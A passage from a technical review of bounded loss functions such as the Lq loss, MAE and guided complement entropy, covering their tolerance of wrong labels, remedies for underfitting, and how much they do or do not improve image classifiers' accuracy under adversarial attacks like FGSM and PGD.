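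Larger training steps don't solve the problem. Under the MAE, an image at $p=0.5$ has 25 times the gradient of one at $p=0.01$, so steps large enough for the start of training would be far too large later. At $q=0.7$ the ratio is about 8. When Ou and Zhang compared losses, they rescaled each one so that its largest possible weight was 1, and the MAE still failed with many classes. They trained on correct labels only, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has similar small images in 100 classes. They tuned the losses' settings on CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy in percent.

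| Loss | CIFAR-10: training / test | CIFAR-100: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100.0 / 93.0 | 100.0 / 71.0 |
| Lq | 100.0 / 92.8 | 99.9 / 70.1 |
| MAE | 98.7 / 91.9 | 10.3 / 9.9 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 99.9 / 91.2 | 31.6 / 29.7 |
| Normalised cross-entropy plus MAE | 99.7 / 92.4 | 92.3 / 68.3 |

The same network fitted the CIFAR-100 training images almost perfectly with cross-entropy, so it was large enough for the task. With the MAE, its average update was about 300 times smaller, and the learning rate decayed before most images had gained any weight. Normalised cross-entropy fails because its weights start high but shrink too quickly. The MAE's weights rise later in training, so adding the two losses largely fixed both problems.

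Zhang and Sabuncu had found the same contrast with a different training method. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, training with the MAE reached at most 38.29% test accuracy in 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), while training with cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, raising $q$ slowed training and lowered the final accuracy.

### Accuracy with wrong labels

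In their main experiments, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a 34-layer residual network with $q=0.7$ and replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones. They averaged five runs, using each network from the epoch with its highest validation accuracy. The figures are percent accuracy on test images with correct labels.

| Data and loss | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
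| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 87.0 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MAE | 83.7 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Lq | 89.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10, truncated Lq | 89.7 | 87.6 | 82.7 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 58.7 | 48.2 | 37.4 | 18.1 |
| CIFAR-100, MAE | 15.8 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Lq | 66.8 | 61.8 | 53.2 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-100, truncated Lq | 67.6 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 29.6 |

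The Lq loss performs better than both of its extremes, cross-entropy and MAE, at every noise level. MAE has the strongest guarantee but performs worst throughout, because underfitting hurts its performance more than noise tolerance helps.

These results depend on when training stops. In a second experiment, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels for 100 epochs and reported its accuracy at the end. The Lq loss reached 64.8%, hardly more than the 62.4% an earlier paper had reported for cross-entropy, while the MAE reached 74.3%. They explain that the network trained with the Lq loss had begun to overfit long before the end of training. An exponent of 0.7 delays memorisation of the wrong labels, but a network can still memorise them if it trains for long enough.

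The Lq loss lost its advantage on CIFAR-10 when Zhang and Sabuncu changed labels only between similar classes, such as from truck to automobile or between cat and dog. With 40% of the labels in the affected classes wrong, it reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for cross-entropy. The researchers suspect that the network becomes confident in wrong labels when the classes look alike. Such images have a high $p$, so they keep their weight.

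The truncated Lq loss did better in this test, at 82.3%. With $q=0.7$ and the threshold at $p=0.5$, truncation lowers the cap from 1.43 to 0.55. It also narrows the gap in the sum over labels, from 1.42 to 0.55 for ten classes and from 4.26 to 0.55 for 100. Truncation would discard most images at the start, so Zhang and Sabuncu first train with the ordinary Lq loss on all the data, for 40 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 of 150 on CIFAR-100. Every ten epochs after that, they compute $p$ for all training images with the best network so far and train only on those above the threshold.

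### Remedies for underfitting

Several researchers have tried to keep the noise tolerance of a large $q$ without its slow start. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show that one can make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all labels:

$$L^{\mathrm{sym}}(z,y) = L(z,y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(z,k)$$

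The loss values for all labels then add up to zero. For cross-entropy, this subtraction gives the multi-class unhinged loss, $-z_y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$, which is the average logit minus the labelled one. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the same for every image, so no image loses weight, no matter how well or badly it is classified. For the Lq loss, the subtraction gives a family that runs from the unhinged loss (as $q$ goes to 0) to the MAE ($q=1$) and is symmetric for every $q$, so a small $q$ no longer weakens the guarantee.

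Their other proposal, $\alpha$-MAE, mixes the unhinged loss and the MAE directly:

$$(1-\alpha)\Big(-z_y+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\Big) + \alpha K(1-p)$$

The factor $K$ cancels the small initial weight. When all logits are equal, $K(1-p)$, the unhinged loss and cross-entropy have the same gradient. Training therefore starts with a gradient as large as cross-entropy's for any number of classes and any $\alpha$.

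Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared these losses on CIFAR-100, again with a 34-layer residual network. The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs. In the last column, errors occur only between particular classes.

| Loss | Correct labels | 40% wrong, evenly spread | 80% wrong, evenly spread | 40% wrong, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 | 45.5 |
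| MAE | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Lq | 61.4 | 56.4 | 21.5 | 40.2 |
| Unhinged | 74.7 | 59.9 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| Symmetrised Lq | 74.6 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 41.1 |
| $\alpha$-MAE | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 | 42.0 |

On correct labels, $\alpha$-MAE recovers nearly all the accuracy that the MAE loses. Its lead over the Lq loss depends on how the learning rate falls during training. In the table, the rate declines gradually along a cosine curve. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also tried keeping it constant and dividing it by ten near the end. With 40% evenly spread errors, the Lq loss then reached 64.1% and $\alpha$-MAE 64.4%; with 80%, they reached 38.5% and 37.2%. The Lq loss still trailed on correct labels, at 66.6% against 71.6%. With class-dependent errors, the difference grew to 16 points, as $\alpha$-MAE reached 65.0% and the Lq loss 49.0%.

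A different diagnosis comes from Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*. They blame the combination of the Lq loss with softmax, which makes the loss non-convex in the logits: it levels off for badly misclassified images, where gradient descent then makes little progress. They keep the Lq loss as a function of the probabilities but replace softmax with a conversion that depends on $q$:

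$$p_y = \big(1 + q\,(z_y+\varphi)\big)_+^{1/q}$$

The subscript means that negative values inside the bracket count as zero, and $\varphi$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program finds $\varphi$ by bisection. As $q$ goes to zero, the conversion becomes softmax. The formula comes from a minimax problem in which the classifier minimises its expected loss under the worst distribution compatible with the average features of the training data. The training loss is $-z_y-\varphi$, which is convex in the logits.

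Using this method, Bondugula and colleagues obtained the following percentage accuracies on CIFAR-100. They chose the exponent by validation for both versions of the Lq loss. Their MAE is also a convex minimax version.

| Method | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 64.7 | 52.5 | 42.3 |
| Lq with softmax | 64.8 | 56.7 | 51.4 |
| Minimax Lq | 64.4 | 58.9 | 52.7 |
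| Minimax MAE | 62.2 | 57.6 | 42.0 |

The minimax version gains one or two points when labels are wrong, except on CIFAR-10, where it gains nothing. On correctly labelled CIFAR-100, the usual MAE reached between 10% and 38% in the experiments above, whereas the convex version reached 62%. This supports the view that the MAE underfits because softmax flattens it. The ordinary Lq loss matched cross-entropy on correct labels when its exponent was chosen by validation, so it need not underfit even with 100 classes.

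Both remedies restore weight to badly misclassified images, which removes the cap on the loss. A nonconstant convex function must grow without limit in some direction, and $-z_y-\varphi$ does so as the labelled logit falls. The unhinged loss is unbounded both above and below. Lemire Paquin and colleagues therefore rescale the logit vector to length 1 in most of their experiments, which restores a bound. Success with these losses is evidence for symmetry or convexity, but only weak evidence about whether a cap on the loss helps.

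### The same family under other names

Several research communities arrived at the Lq loss separately and parameterised it differently. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) derives it from Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy that originated in physics. Mao and colleagues treat it as one of the comp-sum losses, which apply an outer function to a sum over differences between logits. Bondugula and colleagues write the loss with $\beta=1/q$ and relate it to the $\alpha$-loss of information theory, $\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\big(1-p^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\big)$.

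| Name | Parameter | Value for cross-entropy | Value for $1-p$ | Value for $q=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lq loss | $q$ | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Tsallis cross-entropy | index $1-q$ | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Comp-sum loss | $\tau = 1+q$ | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Minimax generalized cross-entropy | $\beta = 1/q$ | infinity | 1 | 1.43 |
| $\alpha$-loss | $\alpha = 1/(1-q)$ | 1 | infinity | 3.33 |

The Tsallis notation is the easiest to misread, because physicists also call their index $q$. Da Costa and Modenesi's $q=0.3$ is $q=0.7$ here, and a larger value in their notation means less noise tolerance. The $\alpha$ in $\alpha$-loss is also unrelated to the $\alpha$ in $\alpha$-MAE. The minimax row gives only the parameter of the underlying loss, since that method replaces softmax.

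Some of these parametrisations allow exponents outside the range from 0 to 1. A Tsallis index above 1 corresponds to a negative exponent and gives an unbounded loss that penalises low true-class probabilities more heavily than cross-entropy does. For example, the comp-sum loss with $\tau=0$ equals $1/p-1$, which is 99 at $p=0.01$. Values of $\tau$ above 2 correspond to exponents above 1, which are relevant to adversarial consistency.

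### Choosing q

Zhang and Sabuncu trained networks with several values of $q$ on CIFAR-10 and found that, above a certain value, the network stopped improving before it began to overfit. This threshold rose with the share of wrong labels. A very large $q$ lowered accuracy, so they used 0.7 as a compromise in their remaining experiments. They suggest tuning $q$ by accuracy on a validation set, which is training data held back for such choices.

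The validation labels may also be wrong. If the errors are spread evenly across the classes, they do little harm, and the user does not need to know the error rate. With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, measured accuracy is 4.4% plus 0.56 times true accuracy, so the better classifier still scores higher on average, although a true difference of one point shrinks to about half a point. If the errors depend on the class, the ranking can change. For example, if 40% of the cats are labelled "dog", a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog is marked correct 40% of the time, while one that mistakes it for a truck is always marked wrong. Choosing $q$ then requires knowing something about which classes the annotators confuse, or having a set of correctly labelled images.

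The settings also depend on the noise level used for tuning. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned theirs, including the exponent of the symmetrised Lq loss, with 80% evenly spread label errors and reused them for every other condition, including correct labels. Bondugula and colleagues searched eight values, corresponding to exponents between about 0.09 and 0.95, separately for each noise level.

da Costa and Modenesi let the training program learn the exponent. It cannot do this by minimising the training loss, because for any fixed $p$ between 0 and 1 the Lq loss falls as $q$ rises. The program could lower the loss by raising $q$ without improving a single prediction. They therefore chose $q$ on a small set of correctly labelled validation examples, with a mild preference for cross-entropy. In a toy problem with three classes and a small network, averaged over eight runs, the results were:

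| Wrong labels | Learned $q$ | Accuracy with learned $q$ | Accuracy with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| 20% | 0.83 | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| 40% | 0.92 | 64.8% | 53.2% |

The exponent rises with the label noise, as the theory suggests. Da Costa and Modenesi caution that the value of 0.67 for correct labels means little, because accuracy hardly depended on $q$ there. The values for noisy labels may not apply to other problems. With three classes, an exponent of 0.92 still gives each image an initial weight of about 0.36, but with 100 classes the weight would be only about 0.014.

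If all the labels are correct, noise tolerance is no reason to choose a large $q$, which may reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Only measurements of robust accuracy can justify a large $q$ as protection against perturbed images.

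## Accuracy under attack without adversarial training

The most direct test of a bounded loss is to train one network with it and another with cross-entropy, both on ordinary images, and then attack both. Researchers who did this mostly found that the bounded loss gave higher accuracy under attack, by between less than one percentage point and almost 99. Much of that variation comes from the choice of attack.

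### The S-divergence loss

A comparison from August 2026, by Majumdar and colleagues, centres on the S-divergence loss, which comes from a family of measures that statisticians developed to limit the influence of outlying observations. It has two parameters, $\beta$ and $\lambda$. Following the definition that Jana and Ghosh use, the loss for one image is

$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1+\beta} \;-\; \frac{1+\beta}{AB}\,p^{B} \;+\; \frac{1}{B}$$

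with $A = 1+\lambda(1-\beta)$ and $B = \beta-\lambda(1-\beta)$, both of which must be positive. The loss is 0 at $p=1$. It is highest when the network puts all its confidence in one wrong class, where it reaches $1/A+1/B$, so it is bounded.

Squared error and the Lq loss are special cases of the S-divergence. At $\beta=1$, $A$ and $B$ are both 1 and the formula becomes squared error. At $\beta=0$, the first sum equals 1 and the rest reduces to $(1-p^B)/(AB)$, which is the Lq loss with $q=-\lambda$, multiplied by the constant $1/(1-q)$. Jana and Ghosh's results are consistent with this second equivalence. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, a small convolutional network reached 55.9% accuracy with the Lq loss at $q=0.7$ and 56.5% with the S-divergence at $\beta=0$, $\lambda=-0.7$. For other settings, $B$ corresponds most closely to $q$, because the gradient of a badly misclassified image shrinks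 in proportion to $p^B$. Cross-entropy is the limit at $\beta=\lambda=0$, where $B$ is zero and the loss has no cap.

Majumdar and colleagues print the loss without the exponent $B$ on $p$. Without it, $\lambda$ would only multiply the loss by a constant, and their optimizer, Adam, largely cancels such constants. Yet $\lambda$ made a large difference in their experiments, so their code probably included the exponent. They tried 17 settings on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion photographs. The five with $B$ above 0.8 gave the most common label to all or nearly all images, for an accuracy of about 67%, while none of the twelve with $B$ at 0.7 or below did so. The Lq loss underfits in the same way when $q$ is large.

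### Nine losses against one attack step

Majumdar and colleagues trained small vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another, for 30 epochs on ordinary images. They compared the S-divergence with eight other losses: cross-entropy, the MAE, the Lq loss, the Lq loss applied only to images with $p$ below 0.5 (Zhang and Sabuncu's truncation drops those images instead), symmetric cross-entropy, the fractional classification loss, and two losses based on the density power divergence, which is the S-divergence at $\lambda=0$. The table gives accuracy in percent before any attack for the three losses most relevant here. PathMNIST contains microscope images of tissue.

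| Loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | DermaMNIST | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.2 | 60.6 | 73.2 | 83.0 |
| Lq | 98.4 | 56.5 | 66.9 | 82.2 |
| S-divergence | 97.9 | 55.1 | 73.3 | 84.1 |

The S-divergence figures for the two medical data sets come from whichever of the 17 settings did best on the test images, so its leads of 0.1 and 1.1 points over cross-entropy are little evidence of an advantage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is at least four points lower with either bounded loss than with cross-entropy.

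The researchers attacked each network using FGSM with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They always computed the attack gradient from cross-entropy so that the attack method would not depend on the training loss. For networks trained with the Lq loss or MAE, this choice does not change the attack, because the gradients of those losses point in the same direction as that of cross-entropy. The gradient of the S-divergence can point in a different direction, so an attacker might have done better by using the S-divergence against networks trained with it.

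At 8/255, the Lq loss came first on MNIST and the S-divergence second, with 80.6% accuracy. The S-divergence network lost 17 points to a single-step attack that made only small changes to the images. Other researchers attack MNIST with changes of up to 0.2 or 0.3, six to ten times as large. The S-divergence came first on DermaMNIST, but that data set is a poor test because a network that assigns every lesion to the most common class is right 66.9% of the time, and no attacker can change its answer. Before the attack, the best network was only about six points more accurate than that, and the researchers left networks that always gave the same answer out of the comparison.

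On PathMNIST, accuracy collapsed at 8/255 for every loss. Wrong labels had done the least harm on this same data set, where most of the losses kept a nearly constant accuracy as the share of wrong training labels rose from zero to 40%. Tolerance of wrong labels therefore did not bring resistance to altered images on this data set. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that a robust training loss does not confer adversarial robustness without adversarial training. They note that they used only FGSM and that PGD would be a more rigorous test.

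In their earlier study of the S-divergence, Jana and Ghosh tested four attacks on MNIST, including PGD, and called them white-box. However, they computed the attacked images on a separate, smaller network trained with cross-entropy, then used such images both to train and to test the networks under comparison, whose gradients the attacks never used. The results therefore do not measure accuracy under white-box attack without adversarial training.

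With PGD images and a budget of 0.3, the network trained with cross-entropy reached 99.5% on attacked test images but 65.2% on untouched ones. With the Lq loss at $q=0.7$, the figures were 99.1% and 59.9%. A network that does better on attacked images than on untouched ones has learned to recognise the pattern of changes, as the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues had. In the results table, none of the 30 S-divergence settings matches cross-entropy on untouched images after this training, although one does according to the text. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, every network scored the same on attacked and untouched images to four decimal places, so the attack apparently changed the images too little to affect accuracy.

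### Larger gains in earlier studies

Two older studies ran many-step attacks on networks trained with ordinary images, and both report much larger gains. The first, *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018), compared three versions of DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones. One version used softmax with cross-entropy, and another used softmax with squared error.

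The third version also replaced the one-hot labels with codewords. Before training, the researchers drew a codeword for each class, a list of 128 random numbers between -1 and 1. The network has 128 outputs, which tanh keeps between -1 and 1, and it learns to reproduce the codeword of the correct class. To classify an image, the program picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the output. The squared difference in each position is always below 4, so this loss is bounded too.

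The attacker knew the codewords, and gradient attacks on the two squared-error networks used the squared error as their loss. Saito and Roy ran FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM). BIM resembles PGD but starts from the original image, while MIM adds up gradients from earlier steps to keep the attack's direction steady. The accuracies below, in percent, are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, or about 25/255.

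| Attack | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Squared error with codewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| FGSM | 19.3 | 66.6 | 60.4 |
| BIM, 10 steps of 0.05 | 4.2 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
| MIM, 10 steps of 0.06 | 4.1 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | 4.1 | 60.8 | 83.9 |

The last figure is doubtful because PGD did much worse than FGSM here. It should do at least as well, since its 40 small steps are enough to cross the whole permitted range. The figure would also be extraordinary, given that the best model in Croce and Hein's comparison kept 59.5% at less than a third of this budget. Judging by BIM, the strongest attack here, robust accuracy is at most 24.0% for squared error and 39.0% with codewords. If BIM came close to finding the worst changes, that is still a clear lead over cross-entropy.

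The largest gains in the study are against attacks without a fixed budget. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack left the cross-entropy network with 0.8% accuracy and the codeword network with up to 99.5%. Some sufficiently large change always causes an error, so the failure of a search without a size limit is better evidence of a weak search than of a robust network. Saito and Roy explain that the standard attack assumes one logit per class, which is wrong for codewords. They built a variant based on distances to the codewords and report that their network remained more robust than the conventional one against it.

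The MNIST figures also help show how much the August 2026 result matters. The DenseNet trained with plain cross-entropy kept 94.9% accuracy against FGSM at 0.05, whereas the S-divergence Transformer kept 80.6% at 0.031. The networks also differ in ways other than their losses, and those differences clearly mattered more.

In the second study, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, designed a loss specifically against attacks. For $K$ classes it is

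$$-\,p^{\alpha} H, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log(K-1)}\sum_{j\neq y} r_j \log r_j, \qquad r_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p}$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of the remaining probability that goes to the wrong class $j$, and $H$ measures how evenly the wrong classes divide that probability. $H$ is 1 when their shares are equal and 0 when one class has all of it. Since $p^\alpha$ also lies between 0 and 1, the loss is bounded between -1 and 0.

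To minimise this loss, the network must make the correct class likely and the wrong classes equally unlikely. With ten classes and $\alpha=1/3$, an image with $p=0.9$ has a loss of -0.97 if the other nine classes share the rest evenly. If a single wrong class gets the remaining 0.1, the loss is 0, the worst possible value, even though the classifier is right and confident. An image with a probability of 0.1 for every class has a lower loss of -0.46.

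The exponent $\alpha$ in guided complement entropy matches $q$ in the Lq loss only when the wrong classes have equal probability. The loss is then $-p^\alpha$, which is the Lq loss with $q=\alpha$ apart from a shift and a constant factor. No value of $\alpha$ turns guided complement entropy into cross-entropy or the MAE. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $p^\alpha$ approaches 1 and the loss depends only on how evenly probability is spread over the wrong classes. Large exponents cause similar problems in both families of losses. On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues measured an error rate of 31.9% with cross-entropy, compared with 31.8% for guided complement entropy at $\alpha=1/3$ and 40.6% at $\alpha=1/2$.

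The attack experiments used $\alpha=1/3$, with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. BIM took 10 steps; MIM and PGD took 40. Each cell gives accuracy in percent for cross-entropy, then for guided complement entropy.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.1 | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 0.04 | CIFAR-10, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.3 / 87.7 | 15.0 / 47.2 | 14.8 / 41.2 | 8.8 / 11.8 |
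| BIM | 53.1 / 61.9 | 0.0 / 33.5 | 0.3 / 19.6 | 0.0 / 2.0 |
| MIM | 48.3 / 61.2 | 0.0 / 38.8 | 0.0 / 15.4 | 0.0 / 12.7 |
| PGD | 46.9 / 51.9 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 5.9 | 0.0 / 1.7 |

Guided complement entropy gives higher accuracy than cross-entropy in every cell of the table, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 before the attack was also 0.8 points higher. Some figures again suggest that the attacks were not working properly. For example, tripling the MNIST budget from 0.1 to 0.3 should make an attack much stronger, but at 0.3 MIM lowered accuracy only to 38.8%, while PGD lowered it to 2.2%.

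### Does the cap move the decision boundary?

A real gain in robustness requires a different decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's answer changes. A bounded loss could produce one by giving less weight to mislabelled and atypical images. With cross-entropy, a few such images far inside another class's region can pull the boundary towards that class's typical images, so that only a small change is needed to move those typical images across it.

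In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) study a related trade-off between fairness and robustness. They split the robust error into the natural error, the share of unaltered images the classifier gets wrong, and the boundary error, the share it gets right but an attacker can flip. Training a classifier to have similar error rates across groups, by penalising the gap between each group's loss and the average, can move the decision boundary closer to the data and so raise the boundary error. Their experiments also include the ramp loss, which is a capped hinge loss.

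Tran and colleagues use a theoretical example with one input number and two equally common classes. Both classes are normally distributed, class A with mean -1 and standard deviation 1, and class B with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. The classifier chooses B whenever the input exceeds a threshold. They prove that, within certain limits, the threshold that gives both classes equal error rates is the lowest, the one that minimizes errors on clean inputs is higher, and the one that minimizes errors under attack is the highest.

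The same example can show the effect of capping the loss. The classifier's score is the distance from the threshold, and the threshold is set to minimise either the average hinge loss or the average ramp loss with a ceiling of 2. Errors are percentages, and the attacker may move each input by 0.1.

| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | Error, class A | Error, class B | Boundary error | Robust error |
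|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | -0.67 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 2.3 | 39.2 |
| Lowest hinge loss | 0.00 | 15.9 | 42.1 | 1.7 | 30.6 |
| Fewest natural errors | 0.79 | 3.6 | 48.4 | 0.8 | 26.8 |
| Lowest ramp loss | 0.995 | 2.3 | 50.0 | 0.7 | 26.8 |

Under the hinge loss, members of class B far below the threshold pull it down into the crowded part of class A. The ramp loss's cap removes their pull, and the robust error falls from 30.6% to 26.8%. The mechanism is therefore possible in principle, but almost three points of that drop come from fewer natural errors and only about one from the smaller boundary error. The members of class B that the ramp loss ignores are also correctly labelled, and the error rate of their class rises from 42% to 50%.

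Unlike the single threshold in this example, a large deep network can classify every training point correctly, as Ou and Zhang's did on CIFAR-10 with both the Lq loss and cross-entropy. The loss determines which points the threshold misclassifies, but a network that fits every training image has a boundary that bends around the atypical ones too, whichever loss was used. In that case, the cap can affect only the order in which the network learns the images and the shape of the boundary between them.

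The attack results do not support this explanation either. If typical images were farther from the boundary, they should survive a long attack about as often as a short one, but most of guided complement entropy's lead on CIFAR-10 disappeared when the attack went from one step to 40. If the explanation is right, the lead should also grow with the number of mislabelled training images, so a sharper test would be to train models on wrong labels and then attack them. Majumdar and colleagues tested wrong labels and attacks separately.

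### Smaller outputs and separated classes

Saito and Roy propose a different explanation, based on a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. They found that just replacing cross-entropy with squared error gave trained networks much smaller upper bounds on this constant. When the constant is small, a limited change to the image can raise the loss only by a limited amount.

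A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee robustness by itself. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes all the logits and the Lipschitz constant ten times smaller, but every image keeps its class and every adversarial image still works. An image's robustness depends on the gap between its largest and second-largest logits relative to how fast that gap can change, and dividing both by ten does not change their ratio. Smaller logits are therefore evidence of robustness only if the gaps have not shrunk along with them.

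A cap on the loss also seems unlikely to keep logits small. The cap takes effect where $p$ is near 0, but logits keep growing because of images whose $p$ is already near 1. At $p=0.99$, the gradient with respect to the true-class logit is 0.0100 for cross-entropy and 0.0099 for the Lq loss at $q=0.7$, so both losses push a well-classified image's logits apart almost equally hard. For squared error, the gradient is only 0.0004 if a single wrong class has the remaining probability. Squared error may well lead to smaller logits, but this is because it is nearly flat near $p=1$, which is not true of all bounded losses.

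The codeword network limits its outputs more directly, by capping them with tanh. A one-hot label requires softmax to output a probability of exactly 1, which takes an infinite gap between logits. A codeword entry of 0.9 requires a value of only 1.47 before tanh, and going higher increases the loss. If limited outputs were the source of the gain, the codeword network should consistently beat the softmax network trained with squared error. Against BIM at a budget of 0.1, its accuracy was higher on CIFAR-10 (39.0% versus 24.0%) but lower on MNIST (42.9% versus 49.0%) and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures (8.9% versus 17.6%).

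Chen and colleagues attribute their gain to better separated features. They projected the network's internal representations of CIFAR-10 images onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points together. The classes formed more distinct clusters with guided complement entropy than with cross-entropy. But an attacker changes pixels, and a tiny change in pixels can move an image's internal representation from one cluster to a distant one, so a classifier with distinct clusters may be either robust or fragile.

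One comparison in the study suggests that much of the gain does not depend on bounding the loss. Complement objective training, an earlier method, uses ordinary cross-entropy, which is unbounded, and adds a second loss that evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.04, its accuracy was 33.6%, compared with 14.8% for cross-entropy alone and 41.2% for guided complement entropy. It therefore achieved about 19 points of guided complement entropy's 26-point gain over cross-entropy. Against MIM at the same budget, however, its accuracy was 0.0%.

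### Where the gain disappears

The gain shrinks most clearly when the attack takes more steps. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.04, guided complement entropy leads cross-entropy by 26 points against FGSM, 19 against ten steps of BIM and 6 against 40 steps of PGD. A many-step attack with badly chosen settings can hide this decline, as PGD did in the codeword experiments. In another test on CIFAR-10, Saito and Roy used L-BFGS, an optimisation attack that aims for a chosen wrong class. Its success rate against the same softmax network, trained with squared error, rose from 66.7% to 99.4% when they changed one of the attack's starting constants from 0.01 to 10.

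Larger budgets also shrink guided complement entropy's lead over cross-entropy on colour images. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, the lead falls from 26 points at 0.04 to 5 at 0.12 and 3 at 0.2, by which point both networks do about as well as random guessing. But on MNIST, the FGSM lead grows from 9 points at 0.1 to 32 at 0.3, because the cross-entropy network fails first. Against PGD, the MNIST lead peaks at 8 points at 0.2 and falls to 2 at 0.3.

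The effect of harder data is less regular. Chen and colleagues attacked networks using PGD at a budget of 0.04. Networks trained with cross-entropy kept essentially no accuracy, while those trained with guided complement entropy kept 5.9% on CIFAR-10, 2.9% on CIFAR-100 and 9.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes. On PathMNIST, a one-step attack at 8/255 defeated all the losses that Majumdar and colleagues tried. The residual network that kept 5.9% on CIFAR-10 kept 41.5% at the same budget when Chen and colleagues instead trained it with cross-entropy on PGD-attacked images.

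## How an attack can overstate the gain

Guided complement entropy lost most of its lead over cross-entropy when the attack took more steps. A bounded loss can therefore seem to help when it has only made the network harder to attack with one method. For losses that depend only on the true-class probability, it usually doesn't matter if the attacker computes the gradient of the wrong loss.

### Same direction, different length

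Let $\ell(p)$ be any loss that depends only on the true-class probability $p$ and falls as $p$ rises. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the image $x$ is $\ell'(p)\,\nabla_x p$. For cross-entropy the slope is $-1/p$, so $\nabla_x p = -p\,\nabla_x(-\log p)$. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_x\,\ell(p) = -p\,\ell'(p)\;\nabla_x(-\log p)$$

The slope $\ell'(p)$ is negative, so the factor $-p\,\ell'(p)$ is positive and changes only the gradient's length, not its direction. For the Lq loss, this factor is $p^q$.

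FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so in exact arithmetic it produces the same image with either loss. PGD also produces the same image if it starts from the same random point, because every step is the same. APGD also compares loss values to decide when to halve its steps and which image to keep, but these comparisons give the same results with either loss because all strictly decreasing losses of $p$ rank images in the same order.

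The length of the gradient matters in attacks that add the loss to a penalty on the size of the change, as L-BFGS and the original Carlini–Wagner attack do. Suppose the classifier gives the attack's target class a probability $p$ of one in a million. The gradient of $1-p$ is then a millionth as long as that of cross-entropy, so the penalty may keep the altered image close to the original.

The identity also doesn't help the attacker where the loss is flat. Zhang and Sabuncu's truncated loss has zero gradient when $p \le 0.5$, but a class with a probability just under 0.5 is often still the most likely one, so an attacker using this loss could stall before fooling the network.

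Apart from these cases, a false gain must come from the trained network or from rounding, not from the formula that the attacker differentiates. Training with a different loss produces different weights, and the resulting network's gradients may poorly predict what happens a few steps away. Using cross-entropy for the attack doesn't fix this problem.

Squared error over all classes is an exception because it does not depend on $p$ alone. Suppose a network assigns probability 0.6 to the correct class and 0.3 and 0.1 to two wrong classes. The gradients with respect to the three logits are -0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for cross-entropy, and about -0.31, 0.26 and 0.05 for squared error. Squared error weights the stronger wrong class 5.5 times as heavily as the weaker one, compared with three times for cross-entropy.

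Suppose that slightly brightening a pixel lowers the stronger wrong logit by one unit, raises the weaker one by four and leaves the correct one unchanged. This increases cross-entropy but reduces squared error, so the two attacks move the pixel in opposite directions. Either attack might be stronger, so a tester should run both. With only two classes, squared error is $2(1-p)^2$, which depends only on $p$, so the identity applies again.

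### How rounding stops an attack

For an image, the cross-entropy gradient is

$$-(1-p)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j$$

Every term shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. This would not affect the signs in exact arithmetic, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits.

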